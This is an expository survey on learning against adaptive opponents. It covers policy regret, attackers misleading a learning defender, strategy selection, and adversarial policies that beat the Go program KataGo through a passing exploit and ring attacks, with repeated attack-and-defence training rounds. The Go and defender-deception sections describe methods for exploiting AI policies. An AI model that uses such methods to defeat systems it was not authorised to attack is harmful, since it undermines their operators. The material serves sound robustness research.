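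- Policy regret is Σ f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) − min<sub>y</sub> Σ f<sub>t</sub>(y, …, y).

If the learner chooses at random, both definitions use its average loss. They give the same value when the opponent is oblivious. Regret counts as low if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent into responses that make every alternative look bad, which is what the payment program does.

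Ordinary regret is still useful in a zero-sum game. In the two-road example, the patrol would have lost at most 0.75 a night by always covering the better road, whatever mix of roads the smuggler used. A patrol with almost no ordinary regret therefore loses at most about 0.75 a night, which is the maximin guarantee. But the firm and its supplier aren't playing a zero-sum game. Prompt payment gets the firm better service, and ordinary regret doesn't count that benefit.

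### Opponents who never forget

Some opponents make low policy regret impossible. Suppose the supplier permanently drops any customer whose first payment is late. A learner that doesn't know this may make its first payment late, and nothing it learns afterwards will bring the supplier back.

The proof by Arora and colleagues uses this to construct, for any learner, an opponent that causes high policy regret. The learner plays some action y first with probability p greater than zero. The opponent gives the learner a loss of 1 in every later round if its first action was y, and no loss otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner loses p(T − 1) on average, whereas always playing a different action would have led to no loss. With two actions, one must have a p of at least one half, so choosing it as y makes the learner's policy regret over 100 rounds at least 49.5. Its ordinary regret is zero, because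 after the first round every action leads to the same loss.

An opponent can also do this to a particular algorithm without any such trap. EXP3, a popular learning algorithm, gives each action a probability and raises the probability of actions that have worked well. Suppose the opponent runs its own copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss to the probability the copy currently gives it. With two actions, the learner ends up choosing evenly between them and losing about half a point per round. A player who always chose the same action would lose less and less, because the copy would learn to avoid that action.

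Low policy regret becomes possible again if the opponent remembers only the learner's last m actions. The learner holds each action for a block of rounds and learns only from the block's average. If the firm switches between prompt and late payment every month, prompt payment seems to earn 0 and late payment 4, because each month's delivery reflects the previous month's payment. If it switches every ten months, a prompt block earns 0 in the first month and 3 in each of the other nine. That averages 2.7, compared with 1.3 for a late block, so the learner correctly ranks prompt payment higher.

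For blocks of length τ, longer than m, the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where R(J) is the ordinary regret of the underlying algorithm over J rounds. The middle term allows for the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous action. Suppose R(J) is √J, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the opponent remembers one round. Over a million rounds in blocks of 100, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100, or about 0.02 per round. The same algorithm's ordinary regret without blocks would be at most 1,000.

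With the best block length, this bound grows as T<sup>2/3</sup>. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018), Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no method can beat that rate when the learner sees only the loss from the action it took.

### When the two measures conflict

One might expect a learner with low policy regret to have low ordinary regret too, but the 2018 paper gives a simple payoff rule that rules out having both:

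- The learner gets 1/2 if it repeats an action it has just played twice in a row.
- It gets 1 if its last two actions were the same and it now switches.
- It gets 0 if its last two actions were different, whatever it does now.

A learner that always plays the same action earns about 50 over 100 rounds. No fixed action would have earned more, so its policy regret is zero. But in each round switching would have earned 1, so its ordinary regret is about 50. A learner that alternates between two actions earns almost nothing and has almost no ordinary regret, because every action would have earned 0. Its policy regret is about 50. Any learner with low ordinary regret must earn very little in this game.

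This opponent has no interests of its own. In the same paper, Arora and colleagues proved that the conflict disappears when both players pursue their own payoffs using stable learning algorithms with low ordinary regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last m moves it has seen would, on average, barely change what it plays next. Because a stable opponent would have responded to different moves in nearly the same way, allowing for its reaction makes little difference to the comparison. Several standard algorithms, including EXP3, are stable.

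The supplier is not stable, because one late payment completely changes its next delivery. The theorem also covers only changes to the learner's last m moves, so it doesn't cover what would have happened if the learner had behaved differently from the beginning and taught the opponent something else.

### A 2026 result for games with hidden information

In many conflicts, each side sees only part of what is happening. A network defender, for example, sees some traffic but not the intruder's plans. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studied a learner that plays T such games, each with several steps, against an opponent who reacts to its last m policies. The algorithm works in stages:

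1. Among all the models that fit the data reasonably well, find the one that promises the highest payoff, and adopt the best policy under that model.
2. Play this policy for m − 1 games and discard the results, because the opponent is still reacting to earlier policies.
3. Keep playing it and record the results. The maximum length of this step doubles from one stage to the next.
4. End the stage early if the new results contradict the model.

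Without the last step, the learner could spend a fixed share of all its games on one badly chosen policy.

The algorithm's policy regret grows as √(dT), apart from logarithms and factors such as the length of each game, where T is the number of games and d measures the complexity of the models the learner is considering. Playing four times as many games therefore doubles the total regret and halves the average per game. Arora also proved that no algorithm can improve on √(dT). This lower bound holds even if the learner sees everything and the opponent does the same thing every time, because it still takes many noisy results to tell which of d options is slightly better. Under the paper's assumptions, an adaptive opponent doesn't change how fast regret grows with T.

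Those assumptions are demanding, and they help explain how the algorithm beats the earlier T<sup>2/3</sup>:

- The opponent has limited memory and reacts by the same rule throughout.
- A small change in the learner's policy causes only a small change in the opponent's response.
- A few steps of observation reveal enough about the hidden situation.
- The learner's set of models includes the true one.

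The smuggler, who switches roads abruptly, breaks the second of these.

Arora relaxes the memory limit for opponents whose memories fade gradually. If each past policy counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, and there are 10,000 games, the learner must discard about 100 games at the start of every stage. The planning in step 1 is also intractable in general, even for a learner that already knows the true model. The theorem therefore gives the amount of data a learner needs, but not a practical program for large games.

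### Teaching the defender a falsehood

In all these results, the learner treats the opponent's reactions as genuine. But an opponent who knows that someone is learning from its behaviour may prefer to mislead the learner.

In the Stackelberg games that researchers use to plan patrols, the defender's best commitment depends on how much the attacker values each target. A defender who doesn't know this can try different patrols, watch which targets the attacker chooses, and work out the attacker's values. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can defeat this method by acting as if it valued the targets differently.

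Their example has one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 at either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A but only 1 at B. If it fails, both get 0. If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A three-quarters of the time, which makes both targets worth 0.75 to the attacker. (These models assume that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers, because the defender can make that target slightly more attractive with a tiny change in coverage.) If the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1, the defender learns to split the guard's time evenly.

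| Attacker's behaviour | Guard's time on A | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pretends A is worth 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The even split is the defender's maximin strategy, which the defender could have calculated without learning anything about the attacker. Gan and colleagues proved that in these games an attacker can always get its best possible result by steering the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy guards each target some but not all of the time, every optimal deception leads to it. One optimal deception is to pretend that the game is zero-sum.

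This is because the defender can always play the maximin strategy. In the example, guarding each target half the time limits the defender's loss to 0.5, so it will never choose a patrol under which it expects to lose more. The target that the attacker hits must therefore be guarded at least half the time. The best possible outcome for the attacker is to hit A when A is guarded exactly half the time, and it can achieve this by pretending that the game is zero-sum.

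The proposed remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to a policy for how it will patrol after each thing it might learn. In the example, suppose the attacker's true value for A can only be 3 or 1. The defender could announce that if the value seems to be 3, it will guard A 75% of the time and B 25%, and if the value seems to be 1, it will guard A 50% of the time and B 49%. An attacker who pretends that A is worth 1 then has to hit B to keep up the pretence, and gains 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would gain by being honest. Against an attacker who really does value both targets at 1, the change lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.01.

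Gan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cruder policy that takes one percentage point off B's protection whatever the defender learns. This also removes the attacker's reason to deceive, but it can hurt the defender. An honest attacker who values A at 3 would face 75% protection on A and 24% on B, so it would prefer B, and the defender would lose 0.76. The adjustment therefore has to depend on what the defender has learned. For a finite list of possible attackers, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the best policy, measured by the worst ratio between the defender's result and what it would get if the attacker were honest. Under that policy, no attacker on the list gains by lying.

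In their simulations on random games, a defender who ignored manipulation usually lost very little. The loss became large once the researchers added an attacker with exactly opposed interests to the list of possibilities, because every other attacker could then imitate that one. The best policy recovered most of the loss, and sometimes nearly all of it. So the danger depends on whether the defender would believe that the game is zero-sum, and in security it often would. The analysis also assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely, and it ignores what the deception costs while the defender is still learning. (The section on laboratory security games describes simulated attackers who mislead a model of their behaviour.)

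### Choosing a strategy by practice games

A player can also try out a strategy in practice games before using it in one that counts, but the opponent gets to practise too. In the stone game from *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. One strategy leaves the opponent with four stones. The opponent should take one, but if it takes two, the player takes the remaining two and wins.

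Suppose the opponent makes this mistake 80% of the time at first, and each game multiplies that probability by 0.99. After 29 practice games, the player will have won about 20, or 70%, but the chance of winning the next game will have just fallen below 60%. If the player needs a 60% chance, relying on the practice record will lead to the wrong decision.

The paper's goal is a procedure that meets two requirements. The probability that it selects a strategy that has fallen below the target should be at most ε. The probability that it selects, within a fixed number of games, a strategy that stays a given margin above the target should be at least 1 − ε.

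Suppose ε is 5% and the player stops as soon as the record contains enough wins, whatever the threshold. An opponent who sees the same games knows when that moment arrives, so it can keep making the mistake until then and correct it just before the game that counts. Up to the moment of stopping, its record is identical to that of an opponent who never learns. The player may select the strategy against the cunning opponent at most 5% of the time, so the same limit applies against the one who never learns, even though selecting it there would be right. Stricter standards of evidence don't help, because all the evidence comes from before the correction. Flipping a secret coin over whether to use the strategy doesn't help either if the stopping time is predictable, so the time itself has to be random and secret.

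Even then, the opponent can pick a game in advance, say the 40th, and correct its mistake right after that game. The probability that the player stops and selects the strategy after exactly 40 games must therefore be at most ε, and the same is true for any other number of games. Against an opponent who never learns, these probabilities must add up to at least 1 − ε, so the player needs at least 0.95/0.05 = 19 possible stopping times with ε at 5%, and at least 99 with ε at 1%.

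This is why the number of practice games grows as 1/ε. In an ordinary statistical test, each game multiplies the strength of the evidence by some factor on average, so the number of games grows only as log(1/ε). Cutting ε from 5% to 0.5% takes about 1.8 times as many games in such a test, but about ten times as many against an opponent who may be watching. The player needs the extra games even if the opponent never adapts, because the player cannot rule out from the practice games that the opponent will correct its play after the last one.

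The paper's procedure first draws a secret number between 0 and 1. It keeps a score that rises only when the evidence for the strategy reaches a new high, and by at most ε per game. It selects the strategy when the score passes the secret number. If the opponent corrects its mistake, new highs become rare and the score rises by at most another ε on average, so the chance that the score passes the secret number too late is at most ε.

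With a target of q and a margin of Δ above it, the number of games needed is proportional to

q(1 − q) / (εΔ²).

For a target of 60%, a margin of 5 percentage points and an ε of 5%, the theorems show that at least 120 games are necessary and that 102,400 are enough if the margin lasts. This range is wide, so the formula is more useful for comparing cases than for planning a particular test. If the opponent can wipe out the margin in fewer than 120 games, no procedure works. The guarantee also assumes that, while the player keeps using the same strategy, the opponent doesn't repeat a mistake it has corrected.

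In one simulation, the win rate of the only promising strategy dropped from 80% to 62%, stayed there for tens of thousands of games and then fell to 59%, below the target of 60%. In about 95% of runs, a standard test that used the whole budget of 96,000 games selected the strategy after its win rate had fallen below the target. The new procedure selected it before that happened in about 94% of runs, after about 15,000 games on average.

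The procedure did much worse at rock-paper-scissors. The researchers used matches that Brockbank and Vul had recorded between 21 people and a bot. The bot counts how often its opponent repeats a move, switches to the move that would beat it, or switches to the move that would lose to it. It predicts that the opponent will do the most common of these, and plays the move that beats the predicted one. The researchers took only the bot's counts after 100 rounds from the human games, and the selection procedure played from round 101.

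Suppose the counts are 40 repeats, 34 switches to the winning move and 25 switches to the losing move. The bot predicts a repeat, so switching to the losing move wins every time. After 15 rounds, switches to the losing move are tied with repeats at 40, and the chance of winning falls to one half.

| Target of 55% | 80 further rounds allowed | 200 further rounds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| New procedure: correct selections | 8.8% | 1.6% |
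| Standard likelihood-ratio test: correct selections | 4.8% | 0% |

The new procedure did best at every target from 50% to 60%, but its success rates at 55% were still very low. A larger budget made the results worse because the procedure's opening trial then lasted 32 rounds instead of 2, and the bot used those rounds to learn. These results show how quickly even a simple counting program can remove an advantage, but not how people adapt, because no person was playing after round 100.

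### Revealing or hiding the rule

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that hiding a rule to keep opponents from learning it can backfire when they base their behaviour on old rules instead.

Suppose a lender decides on one application a day, and each applicant can send either a bank statement or a rent record. For years the lender has approved people who send a good bank statement. It then discovers that rent records identify good borrowers perfectly, and switches to those. If it announces the change, good borrowers send rent records and the lender makes no more mistakes. If it keeps the change secret, applicants must guess the rule from past decisions. Suppose they give each day's rule γ times the weight of the next day's. With γ = 0.9, the new rule takes 7 days to outweigh the old one, and until then the lender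 turns away every good borrower who applies. With γ = 0.99, it takes 69 days.

Shao and colleagues showed that hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In other cases the factor is k, the largest number of true profiles that people can make look the same. People who can't see the rule may alter their profiles even when this gains them nothing. If the decision-maker then wrongly rejects someone, it can't tell which profile they started with, so it learns less from the mistake.

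These results apply when a perfect rule exists and the decision-maker's algorithm doesn't randomise. They also assume that people know every past rule exactly, so hiding the current one only leaves them slightly out of date. A fraudster who has never seen any version of a filter is in a different position, at least until they have probed it enough to work out the rule. The theorems also count only the decision-maker's mistakes. (The section on field trials reports a measured cost of disclosure.)

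### Slow and careless opponents

Most of these theorems concern the worst opponent in some class. An impossibility proof needs only one opponent who defeats the learner, and that opponent may be very different from any the learner will meet. The trap for first moves, for example, requires an opponent who knows which action the learner is likely to start with and punishes it forever, while a real supplier might forget a late payment after six months.

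Positive guarantees also hold against slow and careless opponents who meet the assumptions, but they may greatly overstate the loss. They also don't measure how much a learner gives up by being cautious. A player who knows that the opponent never learns can use an ordinary test, which takes log(1/ε) games instead of 1/ε. The theorems don't show when it is safe to assume that an opponent never learns.

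An opponent's carelessness doesn't always help the learner either. Shao and colleagues give an example with only two candidate rules, in which people mostly choose what has worked best but sometimes experiment. If they experiment with probability 1/√t in round t, they do so about 200 times in the first 10,000 rounds. The experiments become rarer but never stop, and the learner's total mistakes grow without limit even though a perfect rule exists.

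The theorems also assume values for the quantities that matter most in practice, such as how many rounds an opponent remembers and how fast it corrects its mistakes. If a learner uses blocks of 100 rounds and its opponent remembers 200, the guarantee for blocks no longer applies. Whether the patrol should always cover road A depends on how quickly the smuggler catches on, which can be determined only by observation.

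## Contests between game-playing programs

In games, researchers can easily observe how an opponent adapts to a learned policy. They can freeze a program's policy so that it stops learning, then let an opponent practise against it for as long as they like. The opponent's success gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. Some of the most thorough tests of this kind have used the board game Go.

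### How a Go program makes its own record

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source program, chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

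KataGo doesn't need a record of human games, because it generates its own by self-play:

1. The program plays against itself, using search to choose its moves.
2. The network learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would find alone, so each batch gives the network something better to copy.

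Self-play does not necessarily protect a program against adaptive opponents, even though the opponent improves whenever the program does. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum games, and an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. But Cui and Du's coverage condition requires a record of every possible attack on the strategy, and self-play supplies only the attacks that KataGo itself would play.

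### An adversary that loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from a random network and could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its training resembled self-play, with three changes:

- It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
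- When its search considered KataGo's replies, it took them from KataGo's network. This requires a copy of the program that one can query, but not access to the numbers inside the network.
- It faced early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, then the latest version with more and more search. A random beginner would have lost every game against the full program and learned little.

The first adversary won through a scoring technicality. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory that human players would agree to remove at the end of the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, territory containing those stones did not count. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while its moves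 could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a completely different attack. The new adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group first, but its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

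| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of its games. (With only 50 games, the true figure in the last row could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.)

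If the players take each colour equally often, a perfect player would win at least half the games against anyone. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. The adversary doesn't win by playing better Go in general, since it loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. A program's strength against ordinary opponents can therefore be a very poor guide to its exploitability.

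Another group's parallel attack, which Wang and colleagues describe, also worked against a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. The adversary won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

Training the ring adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but copying its attack took far less. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people later used the same idea against several other programs, including ones whose code is secret. The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It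 still chose its moves as if its opponent would reply like KataGo, whereas the human expert could adjust the attack to the opponent.

### Training on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

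*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports, as its main result for this defence, that further training raised the old adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. The win rate depends on how much the defended program searches. Against KataGo's December 2023 version, the paper's updated ring adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536.

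Another attack, which doesn't use a ring, sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture immediately, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it, so a group that KataGo had counted as captured survives. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. A person could avoid the trap by not offering the stones.

KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the program's training in February 2024. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the other adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which beat the May version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It started from an adversary that Wang and colleagues had already trained, and needed only 293 more days on one graphics processor, less than 1%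 of the 41,511 such days that went into KataGo.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

An obvious improvement is to repeat the process before releasing the program. Tseng and colleagues started from the KataGo version that Wang and colleagues had attacked. They trained the defender against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved defender, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the defender's games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its skill at normal Go.

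With a moderate amount of search, the final defender beat all the adversaries it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games. But the adversary from the ninth round, which no defender had trained against, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A new adversary, trained without access to the intermediate defenders, won 81% at 512 visits.

| Defended program | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Attack's computing as a share of the program's |
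|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds, fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The last column makes attacks look smaller than they would if compared with the defence alone, because it includes all of KataGo's ordinary training. The nine-round program took 28,296 processor-days in total, of which about 6,600 went into the defence. The fresh adversary took 1,401 processor-days, or about 21% as much as the defence. Most of the defence's computing went into training adversaries, because the defender needs them to practise against. Over the nine rounds, this took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

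The defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the nine-round program in 66% of games.

More search reduced the fresh adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, and another new adversary's from 91% to 5%. It helped much less against the ninth adversary, even though that adversary had trained only against defenders using up to 512 visits. A program that does well against one adversary after extra search may therefore still lose to another with the same amount of search.

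### Changing the network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might evaluate a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but a ring adversary trained against it won 78% of games even when the program used 65,536 visits.

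The original adversary, which had never played the transformer program, also won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Any wins are surprising because the adversary is so weak at Go. These results show that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, but not that a transformer is as easy to attack as a convolutional network, because this program had far less training than KataGo and the attack on it used over four times as much computing in total. The total was higher mostly because the attack started from the existing adversary.

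Alternating convolutional and transformer layers may help defend against the ring attack. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that this design greatly reduced the attack's success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program whose only opponent shares a weakness may never discover it. If so, training on examples of the attack should help, and it did, but only against attacks close to those examples. The later adversaries still built rings, and mostly varied the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person would see these as the same attack with the same simple answer, but the programs had to learn each variation separately.

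### Go in 2026

In July 2026, South Korea's Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1. In each game, Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, reports that Shin lost the first game heavily after an unexpected early move and won the last by 11.5 points.

Shin changed tactics after losing the first game. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, he opened the second with a long standard sequence that filled part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

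The player adapted between games, but the weakness he used was the handicap. The report describes him carefully defending a lead, not making a ring attack. The match therefore shows how far ahead of people KataGo was under those conditions, though only roughly, because there were just three games. It doesn't show whether the ring weakness persists. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, when KataGo's developers had just begun releasing a larger and stronger network.

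### OpenAI Five against the public

People can also search for weaknesses without training an adversary. In April 2019, just after OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the team video game Dota 2, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once.

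If every team had played equally often with the same chance of winning, we would expect almost no repeat winners. Some teams may have found a tactic that worked and used it again. But stronger teams would also win more often without discovering anything, and keen teams made more attempts. To separate these explanations, we would need the order of each team's results, to see whether its win rate jumped after a particular game.

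OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate against the public is also weak evidence of low exploitability. The teams playing it had only four days and no copy to practise on. Players and professionals used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weaknesses in that time.

### How far to trust a record in poker

Like the patrol, a poker program can use either a safe strategy or a best response to its opponents' past play. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy is safe but is not tailored to exploit a player who bluffs too often or folds too easily.

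Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The program computes an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent follows the record with probability w and is otherwise free to choose the best reply to the program's policy. A larger w makes the policy rely more on the record. With w = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with w = 1 it is a best response to the record.

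The two-road patrol has a simple solution. If it covers road A with probability p of at least 0.75, it loses 2.4 − 2.2p when the smuggler behaves as recorded and p when the smuggler responds as well as possible. The average to minimise is

w(2.4 − 2.2p) + (1 − w)p = 2.4w + (1 − 3.2w)p.

This rises with p if w is below 1/3.2, or 5/16, and falls with p if w is above it. (Values of p below 0.75 are never better, because raising p then helps against both kinds of smuggler.)

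| Chance of covering A | Loss if the record holds | Worst-case loss | Average with w = 0.2 | Average with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The best policy jumps from p = 0.75 to p = 1 as soon as trust passes 5/16. A patrol with 30% trust should therefore choose 0.75 and one with 33% trust should choose 1, although neither could justify such a precise number. It may be easier to decide the largest loss the patrol can accept. A patrol that can accept a worst-case loss of 0.9 would choose p = 0.9, and would lose 0.42 if the smuggler kept to the record.

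Poker has far more situations, and the level of trust at which the best action changes can differ between them, so the policy usually changes more gradually. In Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found policies that still profited from an opponent's habits and were much less exploitable than a best response. They also proved that a restricted Nash response does best against the recorded opponent among all policies that are no more exploitable than it is.

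### When parts of the record are thin

A single value of w gives every part of the record equal trust. But a poker program may have thousands of observations of an opponent's first bet and only two of their reply to a large final raise. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) introduced the data-biased response, which makes the trust depend on the number of observations in each situation. Where there are none, the program assumes that the opponent could play anything.

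Suppose the patrol has records of 1,000 clear nights and 3 foggy ones, with road A carrying about 80% of cargoes in both. If the patrol sets its trust to n/(n + 10) after n observations, trust is 99% on clear nights and 23% on foggy ones. The patrol always covers A on clear nights and covers it with probability 0.75 in fog. Records of five foggy nights would raise trust above 5/16.

The patrol can't tell from the number of observations whether the smuggler will keep the same habits after seeing its new rule. It should therefore limit its trust in those observations according to how likely the smuggler is to react, and it can't set that limit from the number of observations either.

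### Better models of an opponent

Even an opponent who never changes strategy can be hard to model. In poker, a player who folds usually doesn't show their cards, so the record omits the hands they folded. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) examines a method that picks a limited number of candidate strategies before play begins. The method weights each candidate by how well that candidate explains the moves seen so far, then plays a best response to the weighted average.

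Ganzfried proves that this model may never approach the opponent's true strategy, however long they play. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays each move a third of the time, and the method has these candidates:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% |

An equal mixture of the three would match the opponent exactly. But candidate 1 fits a long record slightly better than the other two, and with more data this advantage grows until candidate 1 has all the weight. The program then plays scissors every time. This doesn't hurt its average result against the random opponent, but an opponent who noticed could play rock and win every round.

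Ganzfried's alternative searches all of the opponent's possible strategies, rather than a sample, for the one that is most probable given the observations and the program's initial beliefs. It can do this efficiently, and it converges to the opponent's true strategy if the observations are informative enough. Convergence is guaranteed only when the opponent's strategy doesn't change, a setting Ganzfried calls perhaps the simplest possible.

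Even when a program correctly identifies the most likely type of opponent, the best response to that type may not earn the most on average. Suppose a program assigns a 60% probability to an opponent being type X and 40% to type Y. The response designed for X earns 10 against X and 0 against Y, while the one designed for Y earns 7 against X and 8 against Y. The response designed for X then earns 6 on average, and the one designed for Y earns 7.4.

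Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, compared ways of choosing a pursuit policy in simulated chases. They trained evaders and pursuers at successive levels, each as a best response to the opponent one level below. One controller estimated the evader's level and used the matching pursuit policy. Another learned to choose among the same policies based on how well the chase went. The second controller did better, and often chose a policy that didn't match the evader's true level.

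One reason may be that switching policies mid-chase leads to positions that never came up in the matching policy's training. Training the first controller on chases it had directed improved its estimates and results but didn't close the gap. In these experiments, the controller had to find out which opponent it was facing, but the evader kept one policy throughout each chase and didn't learn about the controller.

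### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted Nash response accepts some risk from the start. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes when a program can exploit an opponent's habits and still do at least as well over the whole series, on average, as the maximin strategy guarantees. The program waits for the opponent to make a mistake that would lose something even against an equilibrium strategy, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. It can then risk up to the value of that gift on exploiting the opponent.

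The two-road game contains no gifts, because when the patrol covers A with probability 0.75, the smuggler does equally well on either road. Even the most predictable smuggler does no worse against that patrol. The patrol can't exploit the 80% record without risking a loss above 0.75.

Suppose there is a third road, C, with a permanent checkpoint, so the defender loses only 0.25 when a cargo is sent there. A sensible smuggler would never use it. If the smuggler does use it once while the patrol is playing its maximin strategy, the defender loses 0.5 less than the guaranteed 0.75 and gains a credit of 0.5. "Always A" risks a loss of 1, which is 0.25 above the guarantee, so the credit covers two nights of it. If the smuggler takes B on both nights, the credit is used up and the patrol returns to the maximin strategy, which guarantees 0.75. If the smuggler takes A on the first night, the defender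 loses nothing, the credit rises by 0.75 and the patrol can continue with "Always A".

Over 100 nights, the patrol's expected loss is still at most 75, whatever the smuggler does. The credit has to exclude luck. If the patrol plays its maximin strategy and happens to intercept a cargo on road A, its actual loss is zero, but its expected loss against the smuggler's choice was 0.75, so it gets no credit for the difference.

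This protects the patrol even against a smuggler who makes a deliberate mistake to lure it into a trap, because the patrol can lose only what it gained from the mistake. But the program must know the game's value and be able to tell an opponent's mistake from good luck, which is much easier in a small game with known payoffs than in a customs service.

### Libratus repairs itself overnight

The poker program Libratus used its opponents' behaviour to find gaps in its own policy. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes the 2017 match, in which four leading professionals played the program for 20 days. Players in this form of poker can bet almost any amount. Libratus's prepared strategy included only certain bet sizes, to keep the calculation manageable, and early in a hand the program treated any other bet as a similar size from that strategy. The professionals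 could look for sizes that this approximation handled badly.

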